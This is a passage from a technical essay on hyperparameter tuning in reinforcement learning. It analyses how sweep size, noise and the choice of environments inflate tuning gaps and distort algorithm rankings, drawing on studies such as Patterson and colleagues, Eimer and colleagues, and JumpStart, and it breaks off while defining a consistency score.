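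$$\rho_{0.9} = \text{share of settings } h \text{ with } S(h) \geq 0.9 \, \max_{h'} S(h')$$

where S is the success rate. If the best of 64 settings succeeds 80% of the time and 16 settings succeed at least 72% of the time, the share is 25%.

The study tested four algorithms on offline goal-reaching, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without rewards, to reach whatever goal it is given. The algorithms, GCIQL, GCIVL, QRL and CRL, estimate progress towards a goal in different ways. All four then trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on actions that had high estimated advantages. The sweep covered 64 settings of the learning rate and the temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favours those actions. Each setting was run five times, and its score was the mean of the middle three runs.

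In the two AntMaze environments, a simulated four-legged body walks through a medium or large maze. In Cube and Scene, a robot arm moves objects. Each cell gives the best success rate, followed by the share of settings that reached at least 90% of it:

| Environment | CRL | QRL | GCIQL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-M | 0.83; 66% | 0.84; 59% | 0.70; 3% | 0.74; 3% |
| AntMaze-L | 0.54; 17% | 0.55; 23% | 0.24; 14% | 0.17; 2% |
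| Cube | 0.28; 8% | 0.18; 2% | 0.77; 28% | 0.91; 56% |
| Scene | 0.19; 3% | 0.22; 8% | 0.87; 47% | 0.73; 41% |

On AntMaze-M, the four algorithms' best success rates differed by at most 0.14, but a randomly chosen setting was about 20 times as likely to be near the best for CRL or QRL as for the other two. The pattern reversed on Cube and Scene, so how easy these algorithms are to tune depends on the environment.

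In all four environments, the two algorithms whose best settings scored highest also had the largest shares of good settings. With advantage normalisation in PPO, by contrast, higher tuned scores came with more dependence on tuning. The two results are compatible because the share of good settings is measured within one environment, while the gap measures how well a setting works across several.

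The share is relative to each algorithm's own best score, so it can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. On Scene, a quarter of CRL's settings reached 80% of its best score, but that best was a success rate of only 19%. On AntMaze-M, only 3% of GCIQL's settings came near its best score, yet 83% of its settings succeeded at least a quarter of the time. Töpperwien and colleagues therefore report the best and average success rates alongside the share.

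The share also depends on how many runs each setting gets. QRL's share on AntMaze-M was 59% with five runs per setting but 36% with three. One likely reason is that with fewer runs, luck inflates the best setting's score more, which raises the score the other settings are compared against.

The training schedule probably inflated the shares as well. Training had four phases, and after the first, every setting began each phase from a saved copy of the best agent so far. A bad setting could therefore benefit from the progress of a good one. When Töpperwien and colleagues trained each setting without interruption, with three runs per setting, QRL's share fell to 14% and GCIQL's to 2%. QRL was still much easier to tune, but a user who trains from scratch should not expect more than half of the settings to work well.

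Small design changes can affect the share a lot. GCIQL normally updates its estimates using one step of experience. Using three steps instead raised its share on AntMaze-M from 3% to 20% and its best success rate from 0.70 to 0.79. The same change to GCIVL on Cube cut the share from 56% to 9% and the best success rate from 0.91 to 0.71.

Even if a large share of settings is near the best in each environment, the tuning gap can still be large, because the good settings may barely overlap, as with DQN's step sizes in Cartpole and Puddle World. But if more than half of the settings are near the best in each of two environments, at least one must be near the best in both, and it keeps at least 90% of the per-environment tuned score. QRL's shares, 59% on AntMaze-M and 23% on AntMaze-L, add up to less than 100%, so they don't guarantee an overlap or show how well one setting would do in both mazes.

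## Why larger sweeps tend to overfit more, and when they do not

Adding a setting to a sweep can't lower the best score in any environment or the best average over all environments. The tuning gap is the average of the per-environment best scores minus the best average for a single shared setting, so it grows only if the new setting raises the first more than the second. This usually happens, because the new setting gets a separate chance to win in each environment but only one chance to have the best average. A simple model shows how large the effect should be, both when settings win by luck and when they are really better.

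### How much luck adds

Suppose a sweep tries K settings that are all equally good. Each gets n runs in an environment, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of s. Each setting's average then has a standard error of s/√n, and the winner is the highest of K such averages. If the errors are roughly normal, then

$$\text{selection optimism} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \, m(K)$$

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises quickly at first and then very slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment with 30 alternatives at around twice the standard deviation of the estimates, which agrees with m(30) = 2.04.

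The shared setting wins on its average over E environments, which uses E times as many runs. Its optimism is therefore smaller by a factor of √E:

$$\text{optimism of the shared setting} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{nE}} \, m(K)$$

With 48 settings, six environments, three runs of each setting per environment and s = 0.3, optimism is 0.39 for per-environment tuning and 0.16 for the shared setting. Noise alone would create a measured gap of 0.23 between the two.

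A sweep inflates the winning score less when some settings really are better than others, because the best setting then often gets the top score even without lucky noise. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports simulations in which the expected disappointment, the amount by which the chosen alternative's estimated value exceeds its true value, shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart.

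### How much real differences add

Now suppose there is no noise, but the settings differ in quality. In each environment their true scores have a standard deviation of t, and a setting's score in one environment says nothing about its score in another. The best setting in each environment is then about t·m(K) above the average setting. A setting's average over E environments varies less, with a standard deviation of t/√E, so the shared setting is only t·m(K)/√E above the average. Subtracting gives

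$$\text{tuning gap} \approx t \, m(K)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}\right)$$

The table is for six environments, with s = 0.3, t = 0.2 and three runs per setting. The optimism columns show the case where all settings are equally good, and the last column shows the case with no noise.

| Settings tried | m(K) | Optimism, per-environment | Optimism, shared | True tuning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
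| 10 | 1.54 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 72 | 2.39 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 625 | 3.10 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Going from 10 settings to 48 adds about as much to the gap as going from 48 to several hundred. The model predicts too large an effect for very large sweeps if scores have a ceiling. On the CDF scale, no score can exceed 1, so once a sweep contains a nearly perfect setting for an environment, further settings can't raise the best score in that environment much.

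In practice, a setting that does well in one environment often does well in others too. If the correlation between a setting's scores in any two environments is ρ, the formula becomes

$$\text{tuning gap} \approx t \, m(K)\left(1 - \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{E}}\right)$$

The formula reduces to the earlier one when ρ = 0, and the gap is zero when ρ = 1 because the same setting is best in every environment. For 48 settings, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 shrinks the gap from 0.26 to 0.11. Negative correlations make the gap larger. With six environments, the lowest possible common correlation is −0.2, where every setting has the same average and the gap reaches its maximum of t·m(K), or 0.45.

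A larger sweep can increase optimism without changing the tuning gap between true means. Suppose an experimenter adds a hyperparameter that has no effect and tries three values of it. The sweep now has three times as many settings, but the gap stays the same because the new settings have the same true means as the old ones. Optimism still grows because each duplicate setting has its own runs, and so its own chance of being lucky.

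### How the method of measurement changes the gap

When settings differ in quality and runs are noisy, part of the winner's lead is real and part is luck. The balance depends on

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + s^2/n}}$$

which is the correlation between the settings' measured scores and their true ones. In the running example, r is 0.76. The same 48 settings and six uncorrelated environments can then yield four different gaps:

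| Where the scores come from | Expected gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True means | t·m(K)·(1 − 1/√E) | 0.26 |
| The tuning runs themselves | (t/r)·m(K)·(1 − 1/√E) | 0.35 |
| Fresh runs of the settings chosen with three runs | r·t·m(K)·(1 − 1/√E) | 0.20 |
| Near-perfect per-environment choices, but a shared setting chosen with three runs | t·m(K)·(1 − r/√E) | 0.31 |

Reporting scores straight from the sweep overstates the gap between per-environment tuning and the shared setting. Re-evaluating the chosen settings with fresh runs understates it, because choosing from only three runs loses more true performance under per-environment tuning than under the shared setting. The last row follows the design of Patterson and colleagues, whose measured drop includes the regret of the shared choice.

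All four gaps are proportional to m(K), so a larger sweep raises each by the same percentage if s, t and the number of runs stay the same.

### Do 72 settings explain the larger drop of the tile-coded algorithms?

Patterson and colleagues attribute the tile-coded algorithms' larger drop in their six-task experiment to the size of the sweep, which covered 72 settings for these algorithms and 48 for the neural-network ones.

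The explanation is right about the direction, but the model predicts a much smaller effect. Since m(48) is 2.23 and m(72) is 2.39, going from 48 to 72 settings should raise the drop by about 7%, for example from 0.20 to 0.214. Doubling the drop through sweep size alone would take more than 100,000 independent settings.

The number of settings could matter more if many of the 48 in the neural-network sweep were near-copies. That sweep tried two replay buffer sizes. If buffer size made no difference, only 24 settings would be distinct, and m(24) is 1.95. The tile-coded algorithms' drop would then be about 23% larger than the neural-network algorithms' drop, provided that all 72 tile-coding settings were distinct. If only the step size mattered in the neural-network sweep, leaving eight distinct settings, the difference would be 68%. These larger effects depend on which hyperparameters the experimenters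 varied, and they would not appear if the 72 settings were near-copies.

For the tile-coded algorithms, Patterson and colleagues varied the number of tilings and the number of tiles along each dimension, which determine what the agent can represent. An agent with a coarse grid may learn quickly in one task but be unable to distinguish important states in another. The neural-network sweep, by contrast, kept the architecture fixed and changed only how the networks learned. Choices about representation could easily make true scores vary more between settings, and the gap grows in proportion to that variation.

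The tile-coded algorithms also learned from each step as it came, without a replay buffer, and they scored higher overall, so their scores had further to fall. Sweep size may also have affected the measurement through the normalisation. In each environment, 60% of the runs in the pool came from tile-coded algorithms, and CDF normalisation spreads scores out where the pool has many runs. At the extreme, if the two kinds of algorithm scored in separate ranges, the tile-coded runs would occupy 0.6 of the scale and the neural-network runs 0.4. The same relative spread would then look 1.5 times as large for tile coding. The real ranges overlap, so the distortion was probably smaller, but it could still exceed 7%.

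An experimenter could use the stored runs to test the effect of sweep size directly by repeatedly drawing 48 of the 72 tile-coded settings at random, rebuilding the pool with equal numbers of runs from each algorithm, and measuring the drop again. If sweep size were the main cause, most of the difference between the two kinds of algorithm would disappear.

### When a larger sweep narrows the gap

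The model describes what happens on average if new settings resemble the old ones. A particular new setting can do the opposite. In the earlier three-setting example, the gap was 0.25. Adding one more setting changes it as follows:

| Scores of the added setting in environments 1 and 2 | Per-environment tuned score | Shared score | Tuning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
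| 0.9 and 0.85 (setting D) | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| 1.1 and 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 and 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |

Setting D is a much better compromise than C, but it isn't the best in either environment, so it doesn't raise the per-environment tuned score. The specialist that scores 1.1 and 0.0 raises that score without improving the best compromise. In general, a new setting shrinks the gap when it raises the best average for a single shared setting by more than it raises the average of the separate best scores.

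Random subsets of a sweep show how the gap changes as the sweep grows. The table averages the gap over all possible sweeps of each size, drawn from settings A, B and C or from A, B, C and D:

| Settings tried | Drawn from A, B, C | Drawn from A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | | 0.075 |

With only one setting, there is nothing to choose, so the gap is always zero. Without D, the one setting that works well in both environments, the gap grows with every extra setting. With D available, the gap rises and then falls, because a small sweep often misses D and a larger sweep is more likely to include it. An algorithm with a good general-purpose setting in its range can therefore look more sensitive in a small sweep than in a thorough one.

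On the CDF scale, extra settings can also narrow the gap by adding failed runs to the pool. If a researcher doubled the pool by widening the search range and every new setting failed, the reported gap would halve, even though the same settings were still the best.

### How often noise produces the wrong ranking

Noise in a sweep can also change which algorithm appears to be best. In the simulated papers of Patterson and colleagues, tuning separately for each environment put the four algorithms in the wrong order this often:

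| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With three runs per setting, the error rate averaged 27% over the six environments. With 30 runs, more than most papers use, it was still 9%.

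Optimism can change the ranking of algorithms because it inflates scores more when runs are noisier. Suppose two algorithms are equally good at all of their 48 settings, but single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. With three runs per setting, the noisier algorithm's best score is inflated by 0.39 and the steadier one's by 0.13, so the noisier algorithm appears to be 0.26 better. With 30 runs, it still appears to be 0.08 better. This may be one reason why 30 runs were not enough in some environments, though a small true difference between two algorithms would have a similar effect.

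One result from supervised learning is more reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language tasks. From each batch of 30 settings, they chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test data. Choosing by test accuracy raised the score for all 40 combinations of model and task, but in 35 of them the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated experiments. When they tuned every model on the test data, the best model stayed the same on all five tasks, and only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks.

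Tuning all the models the same way mattered a great deal. When only one model was tuned on the test data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor. Fregonara and colleagues therefore argue that comparing test-tuned models with each other is reasonable, as long as researchers disclose the tuning.

Their result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The noise in their comparison came from a limited test set, which affected the models similarly. In reinforcement learning, much of the noise comes from training, and some algorithms are far less stable than others. The comparison with the standard deviation also makes the gain look somewhat harmless, because each repetition used a new division of the data, which shifts the scores of all 30 settings together without favoring any of them.

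Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one model with 100 settings instead of 30, and the gain was again small compared with the noise. But they also increased the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000, so the result doesn't show that larger sweeps are safe. By the model above, the extra settings would raise optimism by 23%, while the larger test set would cut sampling noise by almost three quarters.

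### The bias that Patterson and colleagues measured

With ten or fewer runs per setting, Patterson and colleagues found several times more bias in per-environment tuning of DQN than in CHS. They define bias as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G \mid E, \theta^*\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid E, \hat{\theta}\right]$$

where θ* is the truly best setting in environment E and θ̂ is the one that a small simulated experiment picked. For CHS, they made the corresponding comparison with the truly best shared setting. Both biases approached zero as the number of runs grew.

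Both terms are true means, so their difference is selection regret, which can't make a published score too high. Patterson and colleagues conclude that noisy tuning leads to highly optimistic published results. That still holds for scores taken straight from the sweep, because expected optimism is at least as large as expected regret.

The model reproduces the size of the difference. In the running example, per-environment tuning loses 0.11 through wrong choices and the shared setting loses 0.04. The ratio of the two losses is √6, or about 2.4, when scores in different environments are uncorrelated, and about 3.5 when the correlation is 0.5. Optimism, which Patterson and colleagues did not plot, also differs by a factor of √6 in the uncorrelated case.

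### Overfitting to the tuning seeds

The random-search results of Eimer and colleagues, with PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum, show how optimism changes with the number of tuning seeds. Each cell gives the score on tuning seeds and then on new ones, and lower is better:

| Tuning seeds per setting | Acrobot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78, then 137 | 89, then 168 |
| 3 | 88, then 99 | 151, then 159 |
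| 5 | 89, then 117 | 135, then 398 |
| 10 | 108, then 100 | 145, then 150 |

Optimism was large with one tuning seed and close to zero with ten, as the formula predicts. The exception is Pendulum with five tuning seeds, where scores on new seeds had a standard deviation of 486 across repeated searches, so one or two searches that chose very poor settings could account for the result. Eimer and colleagues recommend at least five tuning seeds.

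They also compared search budgets of 16 and 64 full training runs, which comes closer to a test of sweep size. They tuned PPO on three simulated walking bodies in Brax, a physics simulator, using five tuning seeds and ten test seeds. Here higher scores are better:

| Search method and budget | Ant | Halfcheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 16 runs | 2,515, then 5,165 | 2,978, then 3,646 | 763, then 753 |
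| Random search, 64 runs | 6,344, then 669 | 7,891, then 950 | 2,932, then 325 |
| DEHB, 16 runs | 5,745, then 4,288 | 3,993, then 4,928 | 1,788, then 3,167 |
| DEHB, 64 runs | 7,170, then 4,696 | 8,202, then 8,039 | 4,338, then 5,205 |

With the larger budget, random search found settings that scored much better on the tuning seeds but much worse on new ones. DEHB, the evolutionary method that had overfitted badly on Acrobot, improved on new seeds in all three environments.

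The simple model can't explain the collapse of random search. Under that model, going from 16 settings to 64 should increase optimism by about a third, and the true quality of the chosen setting should still improve, though more slowly than its apparent quality. But the model assumes that all settings are equally noisy. Eimer and colleagues found that some of the best individual runs came from unstable settings with poor typical performance, and a larger sweep gives such settings more chances to be selected.

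Suppose half the settings in a sweep always score 0.6, while the other half are unstable, scoring 1 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest. Each setting gets one run, and the highest score wins. With one setting of each kind, the winning score averages 0.64 and the winner's true mean averages 0.55. With 20 of each kind, at least one unstable setting scores 1 in 88% of sweeps, so the average winning score rises to 0.95 while the winner's average true mean falls to 0.16. Three runs per setting would reduce the larger sweep's chance of picking an unstable setting from 88% to 43%.

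This may not be what happened in Brax, though. Five tuning seeds should have filtered out many unstable settings, and Eimer and colleagues repeated each search only three times. On Ant, the smaller random search scored twice as high on new seeds as on tuning seeds, the opposite of what optimism produces on average. The experiment shows that a larger search can end with a worse setting, but not how often.

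Schneider and colleagues have much more data on search length, from 14,400 supervised-learning searches of 500 random settings each. They modelled the odds that a search's current choice was truly worse than one it had ranked first earlier. In their fitted curve, the odds rose with the number of settings tried and then levelled off, peaking after about 380 settings at a little over twice their starting value. This fits the slow growth of m(K), though they measured a form of regret, not optimism.

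### Which remedies work on which effect

Rerunning the winning setting on new seeds removes selection optimism, however large the sweep, but it does not remove regret or the true tuning gap. Rerunning it on the tuning seeds may simply reproduce the same lucky scores. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries 200 settings in each tuning run and shifts the tuning seeds by 100,000 to keep them separate from the evaluation seeds. If all 200 settings were equally good and had one run each, the winner's tuning score would be inflated by about 2.7 standard deviations, but the published results would include none of that inflation.

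More runs per setting reduce both optimism and regret, but with a fixed amount of compute they also mean testing fewer settings. In the model with s = 0.3 and t = 0.2, suppose a researcher has enough compute for 144 runs in one environment. Trying 144 settings once each yields a setting whose true score is 0.29 above average. Trying 48 settings three times each yields 0.34, and trying 12 settings twelve times each yields 0.30. The best balance depends on how noisy the runs are compared with the differences between settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds over the whole sweep, but about equally among the top 25% of settings. A few runs are therefore enough to discard bad settings, but choosing among the good ones takes many more. A researcher could do both by testing every setting with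 a few runs and using the remaining runs on the best ones.

Equal sweep budgets prevent one algorithm from benefiting from a larger m(K). If an experimenter tries 100 equally good settings of a new algorithm and ten of an older one, with three runs each and s = 0.3, the new algorithm gains an undeserved 0.17. Eimer and colleagues recommend the same budget and search space for all methods, and AutoML.org's guide *Best Practices* recommends tuning the baselines with the same procedure as the researcher's own method. But equal budgets don't remove optimism or equalise it, since the noisier algorithm still gains more, and they don't shrink the tuning gap. A researcher who has already run sweeps of different sizes can make them comparable by drawing random subsets of the larger one, as in the test proposed for the tile-coded algorithms.

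There is modest evidence that stopping the search early reduces overfitting from large sweeps. Schneider and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule for one search method. In searches where a loss occurred, the rule reduced its relative size by about a quarter. They suggest that stopping too soon may miss settings that really are better. A search for a shared setting could then miss a good compromise that would have closed the gap with per-environment tuning.

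## Whether a setting chosen on some environments works on others

A shared setting is chosen to work best overall on the environments in the sweep, so some of its advantage may come from features that only those environments have. Researchers can measure this by choosing the setting on some environments and testing it on others. Few have done so, and their results seem to conflict. Settings transferred fairly well in a large 2026 study of learning from recorded data, but poorly between small control tasks. The best values of individual hyperparameters also often changed from one Atari game to the next.

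### How much of the advantage should carry over

The model that predicted the effect of sweep size also predicts the loss on held-out environments. Suppose the settings in a sweep differ in quality, there is no noise, and a setting's scores in any two environments have a correlation of ρ. On the E tuning environments, the champion setting beats the average setting by some margin. In a new environment of the same kind, it keeps on average this share of the margin:

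$$\text{share kept} = \frac{E\rho}{1 + (E-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between environments | 2 tuning environments | 6 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 40% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 72% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 86% | 98% |

A small suite can hide this loss. With 48 settings, a spread of t = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the tuning gap is 0.06 on two environments and 0.11 on six, so the algorithm looks less sensitive on the smaller suite. But in a new environment, the shared setting falls short of the best setting by 0.13 if it was tuned on two environments and by 0.05 if it was tuned on six.

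The formula assumes that the new environment is as similar to the tuning environments as they are to each other. If it is less similar, the setting that scored best on the tuning environments will keep less of its advantage than the formula predicts.

### Leaving out one environment at a time

In supervised learning, researchers estimate performance on new data with cross-validation. They split the examples into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for each part, and average the results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues explain why this does not apply directly to an agent that learns while it acts. The experimenter is testing a learning algorithm rather than a finished model, and can see how well it learns only by running it in the environment that matters, so there is no separate training set to split.

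They propose treating whole environments as the examples and the tuning method as the learner. With n environments, the procedure is:

1. Run the tuning method on all n environments and keep the setting it selects, ĥ. This is the setting to deploy.
2. Leave out environment 1, run the tuning method on the others, and call the selected setting ĥ₁.
3. Run the algorithm with ĥ₁ in environment 1 and record its score, p₁.
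4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other environments.
5. Average the n scores to estimate how well ĥ will do in a new environment.

$$\text{estimated score of } \hat{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The selected setting can change each time. Suppose a noise-free sweep gives these scores:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
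| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The shared setting is B, with an average of 0.67. If environment 1 is left out, B still has the highest average on the other two, but it scores only 0.3 on environment 1. Leaving out environment 2 selects A, which scores 0.2 on it, and leaving out environment 3 selects C, which scores 0.4 on it. The estimate for a new environment is the average of these three scores, 0.30, which is less than half of what the shared setting scored in the sweep. It is also lower than the 0.62 that a setting picked at random would average, because in this example the settings that suit two environments tend to do badly in the third.

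After a grid sweep, this check needs no extra runs, since the experimenter can find each ĥᵢ by leaving environment i's column out of the stored results. Selection also doesn't inflate the estimate, because the runs in environment i weren't used to choose ĥᵢ. The check takes more computation if the search method picks each new setting based on earlier results, because the experimenter has to repeat the search for every environment left out.

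Another version leaves out several environments at once, which takes less compute. With ten environments and five folds, the experimenter tunes on eight and tests on the other two, five times. Both versions slightly underestimate how well ĥ works on new environments, because ĥ was tuned on all the environments and the tested settings were tuned on fewer.

Patterson and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had used the procedure, and they warned that it might have unexpected biases. The procedure also requires a set of environments that represents the one the user cares about. An engineer who wants to control one physical plant usually has no other plants to tune on. The engineer could collect simulators that resemble the plant, but little is known about how to choose them.

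### JumpStart: defaults built from other environments

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, a study from September 2026, includes a test much like the version with folds. The researchers trained 162,864 policies offline, from recorded behaviour, using ten algorithms, 114 datasets and almost a million GPU hours. Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from tasks with continuous actions, such as walking, moving through mazes and handling objects.

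Five of the algorithms ran on both halves, and five ran only on the continuous tasks. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 settings with one run each. They chose some settings at random and others with a method that favours values similar to those that have worked so far. They scored each trained policy over 100 episodes, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the average return in the recorded data.

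The JumpStart researchers used these results to build one default setting per algorithm. They pooled the best 10% of settings from each environment, then took the median of each numerical hyperparameter separately and the most common value of each hyperparameter with a few distinct options. Unlike a champion setting, the result may be a combination of values that nobody has run. The researchers reasoned that good values often lie in broad regions that overlap between environments, so a value near the middle should be safer than the winner from any one environment.

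They tested the defaults on 25 environments in five groups of five, and left each group out when computing the defaults for it. Six of the ten algorithms took part, including behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the recorded actions, and CQL, which learns to estimate returns but keeps its estimates low for actions that are rare in the data. The comparison was with the defaults in d3rlpy, a widely used software library, and with full tuning in each environment:

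| Hyperparameters | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults built from other environments | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning in each environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a score of 1, so lower is better. A score above 1 in one environment can't offset a failure in another. By either measure, the transferred defaults provided about half the benefit of full tuning without any tuning runs in the new environment.

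The remaining difference of 0.23 in the interquartile mean underestimates the tuning gap, because the score for full tuning is the average of the best 25% of settings in each environment, not the score of the single best one. If scores followed a normal distribution, the top quarter would average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 200 settings would be about 2.7 above it. In practice, scores bunch together near the top, so the difference between the best setting and the top-quarter average is probably smaller.

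Other features of the comparison make 0.23 too high as an estimate of the tuning gap. The tuning gap uses the best shared setting on the same environments, while the transferred default is chosen by a median rule and tested on new environments. The 0.23 therefore includes the loss on held-out environments and any loss from using the median rule. A difference between two interquartile means is also not the average difference, since the two means may discard different environments. The 0.23 is closer to what a user would lose in a new environment by using the default instead of a setting that is good, but not the best, for that environment.

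The test may also have been easier than it sounds. The JumpStart researchers often count each dataset as an environment, and their 57 continuous datasets come from only 30 families of tasks. They say they left out the test environments, but they don't mention leaving out other datasets from the same family. The default for one Hopper dataset, for example, may have been chosen using other Hopper datasets.

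To find out why the defaults transferred, they looked at one hyperparameter at a time. In each environment they left out, they estimated which values were common among the best 25% of settings and found the densest region containing 80% of them. The transferred default fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm. A value drawn at random from the search range fell inside it 52% to 63% of the time, so the good regions covered more than half of the range.

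The library defaults fell inside only 33% to 63% of the time, so for at least one algorithm they were worse than random values by this measure. They are therefore a weak baseline, which may explain some of the improvement from 0.47 to 0.70. Comparing the median rule with the setting that had the best average in the other environments would have been more informative.

A combination of hyperparameter values may be poor even if each value is likely to be good. If each of ten hyperparameters independently had a 75% chance of falling in its good region, all ten would be in their good regions only about 6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their check ignores interactions between hyperparameters. They recommend the defaults as a starting point when tuning would take too many resources, not as a replacement for tuning.

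### How many settings and seeds a comparison needs

The JumpStart researchers also measured how the best score improves as a search tries more settings. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings. This fits the slow growth of m(K), the expected maximum of K random draws. In the simple model, the best of 25 settings has 72% of the advantage that the best of 200 has over the average setting, and the best of 50 has 82%.

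The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle than their best scores. One good setting is enough for a high score, but the leading algorithms were so close together that small further gains could still change their order. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising throughout the search.

Tuning can also change which of two algorithms scores higher. On 49 datasets, IQL scored below BCQ when both used published hyperparameters, but above it after tuning.

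The choice of setting affected scores more than the choice of seed in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% with outlying settings removed. These percentages are somewhat biased towards the settings. Each setting had only one run, so the variation between settings includes luck, and the variation between seeds comes from a strong setting for each combination, where runs may be steadier than usual. Still, testing two or three settings with many seeds may only give precise scores for poorly chosen settings.

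The choice of environments can change which algorithm comes first, even when every algorithm is fully tuned. The JumpStart researchers drew random subsets of the 57 continuous datasets and found that the overall winner lost its first place in 25% of subsets of 10 datasets and 15% of subsets of 20. By searching 8,000 subsets, they found, for each of three algorithms, a benchmark of 10 to 12 datasets on which it came first.

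Rankings also carried over poorly between data from different sources, such as human demonstrations, scripted controllers and trained agents. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of algorithms and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It averaged about 0.17 between sources, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

Information about a new task can help in choosing an algorithm for it. In one study, researchers trained a model to recommend three algorithms for a dataset based on features such as episode length and the source of the data, then tested it on whole families of tasks it had not seen. Its recommendations included the best algorithm for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for the three algorithms with the best overall averages. A similar model might recommend hyperparameters, but the researchers did not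 test this.

### Tuning on two of the six small tasks

The results were much less encouraging in Patterson and colleagues' study of four algorithms on six small control tasks. They used their stored runs to simulate 10,000 papers that each tuned on two randomly chosen tasks and evaluated the chosen settings on all six. With three runs per setting, only about 40% of these papers ranked the algorithms correctly overall. Tuning on all six tasks with the same number of runs per task gave the correct ranking every time.

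That 40% is somewhat less bad than it sounds, because most of the errors came from confusing QLearning with ESARSA, the two best algorithms. If papers had everything else right and the choice between these two were random, half of them would be correct.

Even with 100 tuning runs per setting, which leave little noise, the ranking varied a great deal between papers. Most of this remaining variation must come from which two of the six tasks, out of 15 possible pairs, a paper happened to use. The extreme case was DQN on Lunar Lander, where settings chosen on other tasks often did worse than random play, and with three tuning runs the 95% interval for DQN's normalised score ran from 0.05 to 0.98.

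Adding more tuning tasks helped. Three or four tasks, with 100 runs per setting on each, were enough to reliably distinguish DQN from DeepQ in the simulated papers, but not QLearning from ESARSA. This saved no compute, because tuning on four tasks with 100 runs each takes 400 runs per setting, while tuning on all six with three runs each takes 18. Patterson and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too sensitive for researchers to save computing time by tuning on a subset of tasks.

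The test probably understates how poorly the settings carried over, because two of the six tasks in each final average had also been used for tuning. An average over only the other four would have measured the drop in performance on tasks not used for tuning more directly.

### Which hyperparameters keep their ranking on Atari

A hyperparameter setting can suit the length of an experiment as well as its environments. SimPLe, an algorithm designed to learn from little data, outperformed Rainbow on a version of Atari that allows only 100,000 agent steps, but Rainbow's hyperparameters came from experiments about 500 times as long. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the short version without changing the underlying algorithm, and the result, called DER, beat SimPLe. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues,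 2024) uses this case to motivate a broad test of which hyperparameter values still work well when circumstances change.

They studied 12 hyperparameters on 26 Atari games with two agents, DER and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN adapted to short training. They used five seeds and two lengths of training, 100,000 agent steps (400,000 frames) and 40 million frames, for a total of about 108,000 runs. To summarise the results, they introduced the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. For one hyperparameter, it works as follows:

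1. In each context, such as each game, rank the candidate values by performance. Values whose uncertainty intervals overlap get averaged ranks.
2. For each value, subtract its best rank from its worst rank across the contexts.
3. Divide by the number of values minus one, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Average over the values.

$$\text{THC}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\max_c r_c(h_j) - \min_c r_c(h_j)}{m - 1}$$

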